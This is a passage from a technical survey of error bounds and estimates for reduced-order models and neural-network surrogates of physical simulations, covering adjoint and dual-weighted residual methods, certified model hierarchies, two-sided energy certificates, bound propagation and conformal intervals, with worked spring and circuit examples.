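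In time-dependent problems, the error bound depends on whether disturbances grow or decay. Suppose the residual is 0.001 at every moment. If disturbances decay like $e^{-t}$, as they might in heat conduction, the error never exceeds 0.001. If the engineer can prove only that they grow no faster than $e^{t}$, the bound at $t = 10$ is 22, even if the actual error stays small. Underground pressure spreads much as heat does, and Boyaval and colleagues found that the effectivity of their standard bound stayed stable as they lengthened the simulated period from 10 to 200 days, but worsened when they divided the same period into shorter time steps.

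Nonlinear equations can have more than one solution, and the residual is zero for all of them, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Huynh and colleagues studied a thin plate compressed along its edges, which buckles above a critical load. With no sideways force, the flat plate still satisfies the equations above that load, so its residual is zero, although a real plate would bend one way or the other. Their reduced-order model of the plate was about 80 times faster and fairly accurate with 8 snapshots. They had no error bound for it, and concluded that adapting a known theory for nonlinear problems to buckling was not straightforward.

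When a solution has a sharp feature that moves, such as a shock wave or a flame front, the error bound may be valid, but model reduction works badly. Jiang and colleagues explain that model reduction is accurate when the solutions have a small *Kolmogorov width*, meaning that a small set of basis vectors can approximate them all well. Solutions with a moving front don't have a small Kolmogorov width. Suppose a front of height 1 can be anywhere along a line of length 1, and an engineer has $N$ snapshots of it at evenly spaced positions. For a front halfway between two of these positions, the best weighted sum of snapshots is wrong by one half over a stretch of length $1/N$, so its root-mean-square error is $0.5/\sqrt{N}$, which is 10% with 25 snapshots and 5% with 100. To compensate for an effectivity of 8, the engineer would need 64 times as many snapshots.

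A reduced-order model can use several small bases, each for part of the problem, instead of a single large one. *Convergence analysis for a tree-based nonlinear reduced basis method* (2025) organises such bases in a tree, and *A Tree-Based Localized Reduced Basis Method for Parametrized Parabolic PDEs* (2026) extends the idea to time-dependent diffusion. Both methods keep the residual bound, and the second relies on the successive constraint method. The methods can reduce the number of snapshots needed in each calculation, but a poor stability constant would loosen their bounds as much as it would with a single basis.

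### Bounds against the exact solution

The usual method treats the full-order model as exact, and its users often call it the "truth". Zhang objects that the full-order model's mesh error may be significant, in which case matching that model to nine digits is a waste of effort. Zhang credits Yano with pioneering versions of the method that bound the distance to the exact solution of the equations, and develops one of them, which compares two energies.

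In the spring example, any guess at how far the springs stretch gives a potential energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}v \cdot Av - f \cdot v$, that is at least as high as the true one. Any set of spring forces that balances the loads gives a second kind of energy that is at most the true one, so the error in the energy can't exceed the gap between the two. At $\mu = 0.5$, the reduced-order model's energy is −1.333. The only forces that balance the loads are 1 and 1, which give −1.5, so the gap is 0.167, which in this case exactly equals the error in the energy. In a real structure, many different patterns of internal force balance the loads, and a poor choice makes the gap wider than the error.

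This approach needs no stability constant. If the forces balance at every point of the structure, not just on average over each cell, the gap also bounds the mesh error. In the bracket example, such a bound would cover the numerical and surrogate errors but not the model-form error.

Zhang also uses the gap to decide when to stop adding snapshots. The reduced-order solution cannot be more accurate, measured by energy, than the full-order solution on the same mesh, so once the two errors are similar, refining the mesh helps more than adding another snapshot. The method requires a second set of full-order calculations offline to find good balancing forces.

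The energy argument works only for problems whose solution minimises a suitable energy, such as linear elasticity and steady heat conduction. For other problems, Yano developed a version that chooses the solution with the smallest residual in a least-squares sense. *A reduced basis method for parabolic PDEs* (2026) applies a similar least-squares method to time-dependent diffusion, treating space and time together instead of stepping through time.

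## Error estimates for a chosen quantity of interest

The basic reduced basis bound limits the error in the whole solution, but a decision usually depends on one number computed from that solution, such as the drag on a wing. Engineers can often estimate the error in that number much more closely, and sometimes bound it, if they know how much errors in each part of the calculation affect it.

### Why a bound on the whole solution can mislead

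In the example of two separate springs, each carries a force of 1 and their stiffnesses are 1 and $\mu$, so $A = \text{diag}(1, \mu)$. With $\mu = 0.01$, the reduced-order model predicts that both springs stretch by 1.98. The true stretches are 1 and 100, and the error bound is 138.6. If an engineer needs only the first spring's stretch, the error is 0.98 and the bound is about 140 times that, mostly because the second spring is so soft.

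By contrast, a bound on an average can allow a large error at a single point. If the root-mean-square error in stress over a million mesh points is at most 0.1 MPa, the stress at one point could still be wrong by 100 MPa. *A Posteriori Single- and Multi-Goal Error Control and Adaptivity* (Endtmayer, Langer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the error estimates of the 1970s controlled overall measures of this kind, but many applications need the solution only in one region, along a line or at a point.

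The size of the residual is also a poor guide to where an output's error comes from. As Fidkowski and Darmofal explain in *Review of Output-Based Error Estimation and Mesh Adaptation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, a small disturbance upstream can move the point where the air separates from a wing, which changes the lift and drag considerably. They also describe a workshop where participants calculated drag coefficients for the same aircraft shape. The results varied by 0.0025, equivalent to more than 100 passengers on a large transport aircraft, although some of the variation came from different turbulence models.

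### The adjoint problem

Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the unknowns, $J(u) = g \cdot u$. For the stretch of the second spring, $g = (0, 1)$. For an average over $N$ points, every entry of $g$ is $1/N$. The *adjoint problem*, also called the dual problem, is

$$A^T z = g$$

where $A^T$ is the matrix $A$ with its rows and columns swapped. Kast (2017), in *An Introduction to Adjoints and Output Error Estimation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, gives a simple way to understand its solution $z$. Since $u = A^{-1}f$, calculating a single entry of $u$ takes only one row of $A^{-1}$, and that row is $z$. Each entry of $z$ is the change in the output when the matching load rises by one unit.

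The previous derivation showed that the error $e = u - \hat{u}$ and the residual $r$ satisfy $Ae = r$. It follows that

$$J(u) - J(\hat{u}) = g \cdot e = (A^T z) \cdot e = z \cdot Ae = z \cdot r$$

So the error in the output is exactly the residual weighted by the adjoint solution. This identity needs no stability constant and holds for any approximation $\hat{u}$, whether it comes from a reduced-order model, a neural network or a guess.

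At $\mu = 0.5$, the reduced-order model predicts a stretch of 1.333 for both springs, and the residual is $(-0.333, 0.333)$. With the second spring's stretch as the output, the adjoint solution is $(0, 2)$. The weighted residual is 2 × 0.333 = 0.667, which is the difference between the prediction of 1.333 and the true value of 2. The first spring's residual is equally large, but its weight is zero because the springs are not connected.

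In a fluid, the adjoint solution shows where errors affect the quantity of interest. Kast calculates one for the drag on an airfoil (a wing section). It has a "wake" that extends upstream from the leading edge, opposite to the airfoil's physical wake, because a disturbance there will flow onto the airfoil and change the drag.

### Correcting the output

Solving the adjoint problem exactly takes a linear calculation as large as the full-order model, which a surrogate is meant to avoid. Engineers therefore use an approximation $\tilde{z}$, which splits the error into two parts:

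$$J(u) - J(\hat{u}) = \underbrace{\tilde{z} \cdot r}_{\text{correction}} + \underbrace{(z - \tilde{z}) \cdot r}_{\text{remaining error}}$$

If the engineer reuses the adjoint solution from $\mu = 1$, which is $(0, 1)$, the correction is 0.333. This raises the predicted stretch from 1.333 to 1.667 and halves the error.

The engineer can bound the remaining error by calculating a residual for the adjoint problem too, $r^* = g - A^T\tilde{z}$. The remaining error equals $r^* \cdot e$, and the stability constant $\alpha$ limits the size of $e$, so

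$$|(z - \tilde{z}) \cdot r| \le \frac{|r|\,|r^*|}{\alpha}$$

Here $|r| = 0.471$, $|r^*| = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so the remaining error is at most 0.471, and the true stretch lies between 1.195 and 2.138. The bound on the whole solution gives a range twice as wide, 1.333 ± 0.943.

The advantage grows as the models improve. If both residuals become ten times smaller, this bound becomes a hundred times smaller, while the bound on the whole solution becomes only ten times smaller. Boyaval, Le Bris and colleagues (2010), in *Reduced basis techniques for stochastic problems*, describe the special case of a *compliant* output, where the matrix is symmetric and $g$ is the same as the load $f$. The adjoint problem is then identical to the original one, so the same residual can be used for both. This is why Huynh and colleagues needed only one residual for their cracked plate but two for their beam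 and vessel.

The approximate adjoint must not come from the same snapshots as the solution. The residual is perpendicular to every snapshot, so an adjoint built from any combination of them gives a correction of zero. With only the snapshot $(1, 1)$, for example, the reduced adjoint solution is $(0.667, 0.667)$ and the correction is zero, even though the error is 0.667. Govoeyi and Richter (2026), in *Goal oriented error estimation for adaptive sampling of PINNS*, explain that the correction is also zero on a finite element mesh when the adjoint uses the same approximation as the solution, so engineers need a richer one for the adjoint.

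A model that skips the full solution and fits a curve directly to a few computed values of the output has no residual. Boyaval, Le Bris and colleagues point out that this rules out rigorous error estimates of this kind.

### The dual-weighted residual method

Becker and Rannacher turned the adjoint identity into a practical way of estimating and reducing mesh error, the *dual-weighted residual method*. Rannacher, in *Adaptive Finite Element Methods for Partial Differential Equations*, writes the estimate as a sum over the cells of the mesh:

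$$|J(u) - J(u_h)| \approx \sum_K \rho_K\,\omega_K$$

where $u_h$ is the solution on the current mesh, $\rho_K$ is the size of the residual in cell $K$, and $\omega_K$ is a weight from the adjoint solution. The method works as follows:

1. Solve the equations on a coarse mesh.
2. Solve the adjoint problem on the same mesh.
3. Fit a smoother, higher-order function to the adjoint values in neighbouring cells. The difference between this function and the original adjoint solution provides the weights. Without this step, the estimate would be zero.
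4. Stop if the estimated error is below the tolerance.
5. Otherwise, refine the cells that contribute most, aiming for every cell to contribute about equally, and start again.

Different cells' contributions to the error can have opposite signs. If two cells contribute +3 and −2.5, the output is wrong by only 0.5, but both cells need refinement because a small change to the mesh could stop the errors from cancelling. *Dual Weighted Residual-driven adaptive mesh refinement to enhance biomechanical simulations* (2025) therefore uses the signed total to estimate the error and the absolute contributions to choose which cells to refine.

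For nonlinear equations, Rannacher gives a more general identity:

$$J(u) - J(u_h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho(z - z_h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^*(u - u_h) + R$$

Here $\rho$ and $\rho^*$ are the residuals of the original and adjoint problems, each weighted by the error in the other problem's solution. The remainder $R$ is cubic in those errors, so it shrinks quickly as the mesh improves, and the method omits it. The adjoint problem is linear even when the original is not, so solving it often takes much less computation.

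### Drag on a cylinder and an airfoil

Rannacher reports a test on slow, steady flow past a cylinder in a channel, with the drag coefficient as the output. The "true" errors below are differences from a limiting value of 5.580.

| Unknowns | Drag coefficient | True error | Estimated error | Estimate divided by true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 984 | 5.661 | 0.081 | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| 2,244 | 5.594 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 2.1 |
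| 4,368 | 5.590 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 1.7 |
| 7,680 | 5.585 | 0.0055 | 0.0080 | 1.4 |

With fewer than 8,000 unknowns, the drag is within 0.1% of the limit. All four estimates are too large, which is the safe direction, but the method does not guarantee this. In a related problem, Rannacher adjusted the pressure at two outlets to minimise the drag. An adapted mesh with 11,146 unknowns gave a minimum drag within 0.06% of the result from a uniformly refined mesh with 164,928.

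*Adjoint-Based Error Estimation and Mesh Adaptation for Hybridized Discontinuous Galerkin Methods* (2013) compares refining a mesh where the residual is large with refining it where the adjoint-weighted residual is large, for flow at half the speed of sound past an airfoil tilted at 2°. Both methods reduced the error in drag quickly at first, but the residual-based one then stagnated because it kept refining two regions that were no longer the main source of error. The adjoint-based method refined other cells near the airfoil and kept converging at the theoretical rate. The reference value for the drag came from an adjoint-adapted mesh with about 260,000 unknowns, so the comparison would not expose an error common to all such meshes.

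Fidkowski and Darmofal describe a similar comparison by Venditti and Darmofal for the lift of an airfoil with a slat, a small extra surface ahead of the main wing. Adapting the mesh to the curvature of the Mach number, a common rule of thumb, gave slower convergence than adapting it to the lift. The Mach-adapted mesh also placed the lower part of the slat's wake differently and failed to resolve the flow in a cavity.

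### When an estimate becomes a bound

In the spring example, the stability constant gives a guaranteed range around the corrected output, but the guarantee covers only the difference from the full-order model. The dual-weighted residual method instead estimates the error relative to the exact solution of the equations. Because that solution is unknown, the method replaces it with a computable approximation, usually from a finer mesh or higher-order cells.

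Endtmayer and colleagues show what this requires. Suppose the output of the richer calculation has at most a fraction $b$ of the current output's error, with $b$ less than 1. This is the *saturation assumption*. If $\eta$ is the full estimate, including the remainder, then

$$\frac{|\eta|}{1 + b} \le |J(u) - J(u_h)| \le \frac{|\eta|}{1 - b}$$

With $b = 0.5$, an estimate of 0.1 means the true error is between 0.067 and 0.2, but with $b = 0.9$ the error could be as large as 1. The assumption can fail, and Endtmayer and colleagues know of no general way to verify it for a chosen output. Mathematicians have proved it only for particular equations and outputs, so in most engineering problems the result is an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound.

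Even when the assumption holds, the estimate can be consistently too small. Fidkowski and Darmofal give the example of a richer calculation that uses cells half the size. If the output converges at order 2, the richer calculation still has a quarter of the original error, so the estimate captures only three-quarters of that error, however fine the mesh.

### What spoils the estimate

*Linearisation* replaces a nonlinear equation with a straight-line approximation near the computed solution. Suppose a spring resists with a force equal to the square of its stretch and carries a load of 4, so the true stretch is 2. If a surrogate predicts 1.9, dividing the residual, 4 − 3.61 = 0.39, by the slope of the force, 3.8, gives an estimated error of 0.103, close to the true error of 0.1. If the surrogate predicts 1, the same calculation gives 1.5, but the true error is only 1. The estimate is least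 reliable when the surrogate is badly wrong, which is when the engineer most needs it. Endtmayer and colleagues report that the remainder neglected by linearisation was small for the standard equations of fluid flow, but warn that it may not be small in general.

Correcting a prediction with an inaccurate adjoint can make it worse. In the two-spring example, an adjoint of $(0, 5)$ would change the predicted stretch from 1.333 to 3.0, which is further from the true value of 2. The bound on the remaining error would rise to 1.41 and reveal the problem, but a nonlinear simulation usually has no such bound. Fidkowski and Darmofal describe a simulation of a spacecraft's launch abort vehicle in which the error estimate jumped on the finest mesh. The flow had begun to fluctuate slightly, and the adjoint calculation had not fully converged.

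Some outputs have no usable derivative. For example, the reduced-order model predicts a stretch of 1.333 for both springs, so if the output is the larger stretch, it is unclear which spring to use for the adjoint. The corrected value is 2, the true maximum, if the adjoint uses the second spring, but only 1 if it uses the first. Peak stress poses the same problem when the predicted stresses at two places are equal or nearly equal. A safer method is to bound the error at every candidate location separately and use the largest bound, though this requires an adjoint for each location.

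Adjoint error estimates are even less reliable when the output is a switch, such as one that is 1 when the stress exceeds a limit and 0 otherwise. A small change in the stress nearly always leaves this output unchanged, so the adjoint and the estimated error are both zero, even if the prediction is on the wrong side of the limit. The engineer should instead estimate the error in the stress and compare it with the gap between the predicted stress and the limit.

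In chaotic flows, small disturbances grow exponentially, and so does the adjoint solution. If disturbances double every second, one of one part in a million has a calculated effect of about 1,000 after 30 seconds, even if the output can never exceed 1. The same disturbance might barely change the average drag over a long period. Fidkowski and Darmofal cite Johnson's suggestion that turbulence models can ease the problem, since they replace the fluctuations with their average effect. But this removes some of the numerical difficulty by introducing model-form error, which no adjoint calculated from the model's own equations can detect.

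### Adjoint estimates for learned solvers

Since the identity holds for any approximation, researchers have begun to apply it to neural networks that solve physical equations. Govoeyi and Richter trained one network to solve a simple diffusion equation and another to solve its adjoint problem. The output was the integral of the solution over a square. Their estimate followed the true error closely from early in training, including a change of sign at about the 220th pass through the training points. When they placed more training points where the estimated contributions to the error were large, the error in the output fell faster. They call the basic estimator "highly heuristic" because the error in the adjoint network is unknown.

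Another method solves the linearised equations once with the residual as the load, $A\delta = r$, and calculates the effect of $\delta$ on the output. For a linear output, this gives the same number as the adjoint because $g \cdot A^{-1}r = z \cdot r$, and the same $\delta$ can be used for every output. *Shared Physics Responses Recover Hidden Rankings in Neural Operator Libraries* (Liang and Liu, 2026) used this method to choose the best of several networks' predictions when the true solution was unavailable. Across 1,920 cases from two equations, it ranked 99.59% of pairs correctly, compared with 67.83% when ranking by residual size. On reaction–diffusion problems, two valid error bounds ranked only 82.7% of pairs correctly, since a bound limits the size of each error without giving its direction. A correct ranking does not show whether the best prediction is good enough to use.

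Jha, Enakoutsa and colleagues (2026) studied that harder question in *Adapting neural operators for mechanics decisions under changing operating conditions*, using two soft structures that bend in a magnetic field. They predicted the deformation with a neural surrogate and used an estimator to decide whether each prediction was accurate enough. The estimator combined the size of the residual, the size of the linearised response and the distance from the training data, and they calibrated it on cases with known errors. One linearised solve took much less computation than a full simulation, which raised the load in 16 steps and needed at least one such solve at each step.

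The surrogate lost much of its accuracy when the structures were softer and the loads larger than in training. Retraining with 16 new simulations recovered much of that accuracy, but the estimator still accepted some inaccurate predictions and rejected some accurate ones. Some of these mistakes may have occurred because the estimator used only the overall size of the linearised response, not its effect on each output, which an adjoint would have kept. Even a true adjoint might not have worked well for one output of the first structure, because that output was a maximum over eight regions.

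*Layerwise goal-oriented adaptivity for neural ODEs* (2026) uses the dual-weighted residual method to design a network. In a neural ODE, each layer acts as one time step of a differential equation, and the error estimate shows where extra layers would most reduce the error in the training objective. The same weighting can be applied to errors in a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

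## Error bounds for neural-network surrogates

Some inaccurate predictions still passed the check based on the error estimator that Jha and colleagues calibrated for their neural surrogate. Someone certifying a design would prefer a bound on the error, but most methods for controlling the error of an ordinary solver do not apply directly to a trained network.

### Why the usual checks weaken

For a trained network, the nearest equivalent to refining a mesh is training on more simulations, but nobody can reliably predict how much that will help. Singh, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* that part of a network's error comes from its design and from imperfect training, and can persist as the training set grows. When it does, accuracy levels off while the calculated uncertainty due to limited data keeps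 shrinking.

The usual substitute for an error bound is an average score on simulations held back from training. Dovelos trained a network to predict the voltage around the heart electrode used in the mesh experiments, with 1 volt applied. Its typical error in training was about 0.6 millivolts (mV). In one case, the error averaged 0.15 mV at points more than half a millimetre from the electrode, but closer in it averaged 16 mV and reached 64 mV. The electrode belongs to a catheter that destroys heart tissue with electric pulses, so the region close to it is the one that matters. Singh and colleagues write that modest errors can grow when engineers use a surrogate to choose a design or to infer an unknown quantity from measurements.

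Jakeman and colleagues call ordinary simulation deductive, because modellers derive its equations from physical laws, and machine learning inductive, because it generalises from examples. A network trained on solutions to a set of equations is not guaranteed to satisfy those equations, but an engineer who has the equations can check the network's output against them.

### Model hierarchies that check each prediction

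The residual bound for reduced-order models applies to any approximate solution, including one from a network, but computing the residual of an arbitrary prediction takes work that grows with the size of the full-order model. *A New Certified Hierarchical and Adaptive RB-ML-ROM Surrogate Model for Parametrized PDEs* (Haasdonk, Kleikamp and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by training the network to predict the weights of the snapshots in a reduced basis. The prediction is then a weighted sum of snapshots, so its error bound can be computed from the numbers already stored for the reduced-order model. If the network predicted only the final output, there would be no residual to compute.

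In the spring example, the greedy algorithm ended with the snapshots $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 10)$. At $\mu = 0.5$, the correct weights are 8/9 and 1/9, which give the true stretches of 1 and 2. If a network instead predicts weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the stretches are 1 and 1.9, which leaves an unbalanced force of 0.05 on the second spring. Dividing this force by the stability constant, 0.5, gives an error bound of 0.1, which here equals the true error.

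Haasdonk and colleagues combine three models. For each new case, the computer works through them from the fastest to the slowest:

1. The network predicts the weights, and the computer calculates the error bound. If the bound is within a chosen tolerance, it returns this prediction.
2. Otherwise, the computer solves the reduced-order model and calculates the bound again. If this solution is good enough, the computer returns it and also saves it as a training example for the network.
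3. Otherwise, the computer runs the full-order model, adds the result to the basis, and retrains the network to predict the longer list of weights.

The process starts with an empty basis and an untrained network, so it needs no offline stage. Every answer differs from the full-order model's answer by no more than the tolerance, provided the stability constant is a true lower bound.

The researchers tested this on the heating of a building. The 28 inputs described how well the inner walls and doors conducted heat and how much heat each of 12 heaters gave off, and the output was the temperature in one room. For 10,000 random combinations of inputs, the hierarchy ran the full-order model only 12 times, all at the start. It retrained the network after every 200 new reduced-order solutions. After the first, second and third trainings, the network's predictions passed the check in 35.9%, 59.4%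 and 97.6% of cases. A full solution took 216 seconds on average, so 10,000 of them would have taken 25 days.

A reduced-order solution took 4.9 seconds and a network prediction took 2.1 seconds, including the error bound. The network was only 2.3 times as fast, so it had to be used about 2,200 times to save as much time as its training took. *Application of an adaptive model hierarchy to parametrized optimal control problems* (Kleikamp, 2024) reports a similar result for the problem of choosing how to heat the ends of a rod. The network supplied 9,931 of 10,000 answers and the full model supplied four, but the network was only about three times as fast as the reduced-order model. Most of its time went to the error estimate, which in that problem still required solving equations of the original size.

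A poor network makes the hierarchy slower but no less accurate. Wenzel, Haasdonk and colleagues (2023), in *Application of Deep Kernel Models for Certified and Adaptive RB-ML-ROM Surrogate Modeling*, repeated the building test with other learned models. One simple type passed the check in at most 25% of cases, and they stopped that run early. A more elaborate version passed in 86.7% of cases after training on only 40 examples. The bound does not depend on how the weights were produced, so an engineer can try such models freely.

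The engineer still has to choose the hierarchy's tolerance. Haasdonk and colleagues also used the hierarchy to search for the inputs that would reproduce a given curve of chemical concentration. The search failed with a tolerance of 0.015 and succeeded with 0.0125. They then had the tolerance tighten automatically whenever the search stalled. The method also saves time only if a small basis can represent the solutions. If it can't, as with moving fronts, the hierarchy keeps returning to the full-order model, which keeps the answers accurate but saves no time.

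A residual-based error check is rigorous only if each of its parts is. *SL-GreenNet* (Yang, 2026) accepts or rejects each prediction of sound waves in a cavity based on its residual multiplied by a stability factor. Yang calculates both from a discretised version of the equations and calls the product an estimate. A bound on the error relative to the original equations would also require guaranteed limits on the numerical integration errors, the residual between sampled points and the stability factor.

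### Bounds for physics-informed networks

Engineers can also train a network directly on the equations. Such a *physics-informed network* typically takes a position and a time as inputs, and training adjusts it to make the residual small at many sample points.

Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, derive bounds for equations of the form $dx/dt = f(x)$. If $e(t)$ is the error at time $t$, then

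$$|e(t)| \le e^{gt}\,|e(0)| + \int_0^t e^{g(t-s)}\,\delta(s)\,ds$$

Here $\delta(s)$ bounds the size of the residual at time $s$, and $g$ is the fastest rate at which two solutions can move apart. The first term is the starting error after it has grown for a time $t$. The integral adds the effect of the residual at each earlier moment, including how much that effect has grown since. A similar formula, with the slowest rate of separation and a minus sign before the integral, gives a lower bound on the error, which can prove that a prediction is not accurate enough.

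In one example, the solution spirals outwards. The true error at the end was 0.0386, and the lower and upper bounds were 0.0330 and 0.0601. A cruder upper bound, based on the greatest sensitivity of $f$ to any change in $x$, was 22.7. It is so large because it counts the spiral's rotation as driving solutions apart, although rotation doesn't change the distances between them.

The formula requires a bound on the residual at every moment, not only at the sampled ones. The engineer must also know a region that contains both the true solution and the prediction, and establish $g$ throughout it. The lower bound is often useless for networks that start from exactly the right value, because $e(0)$ is then zero and only the negative term remains.

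### An independent checker with two-sided bounds

In a model hierarchy, the same software usually produces the prediction and the bound, so a mistake in the equations could make both wrong. *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (Dovelos, 2026) separates the two jobs. The solver has to supply evidence, called a certificate, with its answer, and a small separate program checks the certificate against a written specification of the problem.

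The method compares two energies, as Zhang's does, and a simple circuit shows how this bounds an impedance. A 1-ohm resistor leads to a junction, and from there a 3-ohm and a 6-ohm resistor lead to ground. The impedance of the whole circuit is 3 ohms. With 1 volt applied, the voltage at the junction is 0.667 volts, but suppose a network predicts 0.7. The power would then be

$$\frac{0.3^2}{1} + \frac{0.7^2}{3} + \frac{0.7^2}{6} = 0.335 \text{ watts}$$

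The true voltages give the lowest possible power, which at 1 volt is one divided by the impedance. The impedance must therefore be at least 1/0.335 = 2.985 ohms.

The upper bound comes from a guess at the currents. If the network predicts that a current of 1 ampere splits into 0.6 and 0.4 at the junction, the power would be $1 + 0.6^2 \times 3 + 0.4^2 \times 6 = 3.04$ watts. The true currents give the lowest power of any that conserve charge, and at 1 ampere the power numerically equals the impedance, so the impedance is at most 3.04 ohms. Both bounds hold regardless of where the guesses came from. The predicted voltage was wrong by 5%, but the lower bound is off by only 0.5%, because a small error in the guess changes the bound in proportion to the square of that error.

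For the heart electrode, the certificate consists of a voltage field that exactly matches the specified values on the electrode and the ground, and a current field that exactly conserves charge. The checker compares the boundary values with the specification, then calculates the energy of each field while tracking rounding errors. The resulting interval contains the exact impedance for the stated equations, so, like Zhang's bound, it covers the numerical and surrogate errors but not the model-form error.

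Dovelos tested two networks that predicted the weights of a reduced basis. One allowed for changes in the ratio of the blood's conductivity to the tissue's, and the other also allowed for changes in the electrode's length. In 18 tests inside the training range, the width of the intervals was at most 0.0021% of the impedance. In 14 tests outside it, the width was between 0.3% and 25%. All 32 intervals contained the true value, as the theory requires. The widening matters as much as the narrow intervals, because users can see from it that a particular prediction has become less accurate.

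The first of these networks also predicted the impedance directly, as a single number. Its errors were 0.02% to 0.9% inside the training range and 19% to 140% outside it, and the checker refuted all of these predictions. Calculating the impedance from the predicted voltages instead gave errors of at most about 0.0001% inside the range. An engineer who had trained a network to output only the impedance would have had a less accurate answer and no way to check it.

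### One network, with useless and useful bounds

Dovelos then tried a *Fourier neural operator*, which breaks a field into waves of different frequencies and adjusts a limited number of them. Its voltages looked accurate inside the training range. In one test, half the errors were below 0.36 mV, and none exceeded 9 mV. Yet the guaranteed intervals were at least 1,000 times as wide as the impedance.

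The cause was the grid, which had cells as thin as a nanometre to resolve the field at the electrode's corners. A 0.1 mV difference in error across such a thin cell creates a false electric field of 100,000 volts per metre. The energy depends on the square of the field, so these tiny voltage errors dominated the predicted energy. The bounds were valid, and the predicted energy really was wrong. An impedance calculated from the predicted voltages was 98% to 99% too low.

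Networks that predict the weights of a reduced basis avoid this, because any sum of smooth snapshots is also smooth across the thin cells. For the Fourier neural operator, Dovelos moved the output to a mesh of triangles with very small cells only at the corners. This alone narrowed the intervals to between 2.8% and 5.1%. Retraining the network to reduce the error in energy brought them to about 1%. Quadrupling the training set from 64 to 256 simulations then made almost no difference, a plateau like the one Singh and colleagues describe. Doubling the number of frequencies in each direction helped, leaving all 12 intervals inside the training range between 0.57% and 0.84% wide.

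Dovelos ran the larger versions after seeing how an earlier version had done on the same 20 tests, so new tests might give slightly wider intervals. Reusing the tests does not affect the guarantee for each prediction. In the eight tests outside the training range, the intervals ran from 9% to 4,200% of the impedance.

The improved network was of little practical use on this problem. Predicting a solution and checking it took about 1.4 seconds. Solving the equations with the FEniCSx package and checking the result took 1.8 seconds and gave an interval at least 200,000 times narrower. A large time saving would require bigger problems, where solving the equations takes much longer than checking a solution.

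The checker also bounds the impedance better than it bounds local quantities. Doctors care about how deep the destroyed tissue extends, and the two-input reduced-basis network gave both upper and lower limits on that depth in only 6 of the 12 tests inside its training range. The bound for each small ring of tissue uses the error in the entire field, so it is often far too cautious. The energy principles in this form also require a linear, steady problem of a suitable type.

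### Propagating bounds through a network

The methods so far check one prediction at a time. Before anyone uses the surrogate, a certifier may instead want a guarantee that covers every input in some range. *Bound propagation* computes limits on the network's output by following the whole range through the network's layers.

The simplest version, *interval bound propagation*, computes a lower and an upper bound for each number in the network. Suppose the input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, one neuron computes $x + 1$, another computes $x$, and the output is the first minus the second. The neurons' intervals are 1 to 2 and 0 to 1, so the output interval is 0 to 2. But the output is always 1. The output interval is too wide because the calculation does not account for both neurons depending on the same $x$.

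*Linear bound propagation* represents each value by a formula in terms of the input instead of two numbers, so $(x + 1) - x$ correctly gives 1. Real networks also contain curved functions, which the method encloses between two straight lines. Each enclosure adds slack, which accumulates from layer to layer.

A neural operator needs a further step because its input is a function, and the usual methods check only the function's values on a grid. In an example with eight grid points, Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, add a ripple to the input that is zero at all eight points and rises to 0.2 between them. A check on the grid finds no change in the input, but the output of the underlying operator shifts by 0.1 everywhere. Their method also limits the slope of every function between grid points and adds an allowance guaranteed to cover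 the error in each integral.

In a test on a simple one-dimensional problem, the input functions could vary by 0.001. The interval method took about half a second to compute a guaranteed output range, which was 56 times as wide as the range found by random sampling. The linear method's range was only 4.9 times as wide as the sampled one, but took half an hour to compute. Sampling can miss the extremes, so the bounds may be somewhat tighter than these ratios suggest.

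### From a residual bound to a solution-error bound

Limits on a network's output do not show whether the output is correct. To bound the error, Hsiang and colleagues bound the residual throughout the domain and multiply that bound by a constant that describes how strongly the equations amplify the residual.

The heated rod from the verification example shows where such a constant comes from. Its temperature satisfies $-u'' = s$. If a predicted temperature has a residual of at most $\varepsilon$, the error $e$ satisfies $-e'' = r$ for some heat source $r$ no larger than $\varepsilon$. The worst case is a source equal to $\varepsilon$ everywhere, which gives $e = \varepsilon x(L-x)/2$ on a rod of length $L$. This is largest in the middle, so

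$$|e| \le \frac{L^2}{8}\,\varepsilon + \delta_b$$

where $\delta_b$ is the largest error at the ends. The factor of 1/8 is the same as in the bound for the straight-line surrogate of the bracket, and for the same reason, since both arguments limit how far a curve can bend away from a line.

The table gives results for four trained networks, each with one fixed input function. The errors are maxima over the domain, except for the Burgers equation (a simple model of fluid flow), where they are root-mean-square values.

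| Equation | Residual bound | Solution-error bound | Actual error | Effectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension (the heated rod) | 0.11 | 0.016 | 0.0031 | 5.2 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 2.9 | 0.37 | 0.0049 | 76 |
| Burgers | 0.27 | 1.0 | 0.0024 | 430 |
| Helmholtz (waves near resonance) | 0.28 | 18 | 0.0007 | 26,000 |

The residual bounds were tight, to within about 1.5% in every case. Almost all the looseness in the error bounds came from the amplification constants, which have to allow for the worst possible pattern of residual. As with the vibrating springs, this looseness is greatest near resonance, so the Helmholtz network had by far the worst bound even though it was the most accurate of the four. For chaotic systems the constants grow exponentially with time, and Hsiang and colleagues report no solution-error bound for the one they studied. They also leave the full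 treatment of rounding errors to future work.

The first kind of experiment bounds how much the output can vary over a set of inputs, and the second bounds the error for a single input. A certifier would ideally want a bound on the error over a whole set of inputs, which neither kind provides.

Hsiang and colleagues also applied their method to a weather model with 572.5 million parameters. For one set of starting conditions, they proved that the model's six-hour forecast for 5 p.m. on 15 July 2023 did not exceed 47.240 °C anywhere in a rectangle around California. The highest value they found by sampling the forecast was 47.194 °C. The calculation took 3.64 hours on a powerful GPU.

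This is a limit on the model's prediction, and the real temperature could have been higher. The bound covers every location in the rectangle but only these starting conditions, because the slack grows exponentially with the number of layers and this model has eight. The researchers could not bound the forecast's error because they had no equation in a usable form for calculating a residual. The starting conditions were themselves a smooth function fitted to gridded weather data, and the proof applies to that function.

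### Conformal intervals

When there are no usable equations, an engineer can still estimate the error from past performance. *Split conformal prediction* does this with a set of calibration cases that played no part in training:

1. Run the surrogate on each calibration case and record the size of its error.
2. Sort the errors. For 90% coverage with $n$ cases, take the one at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up.
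3. For a new case, add and subtract this error from the prediction.

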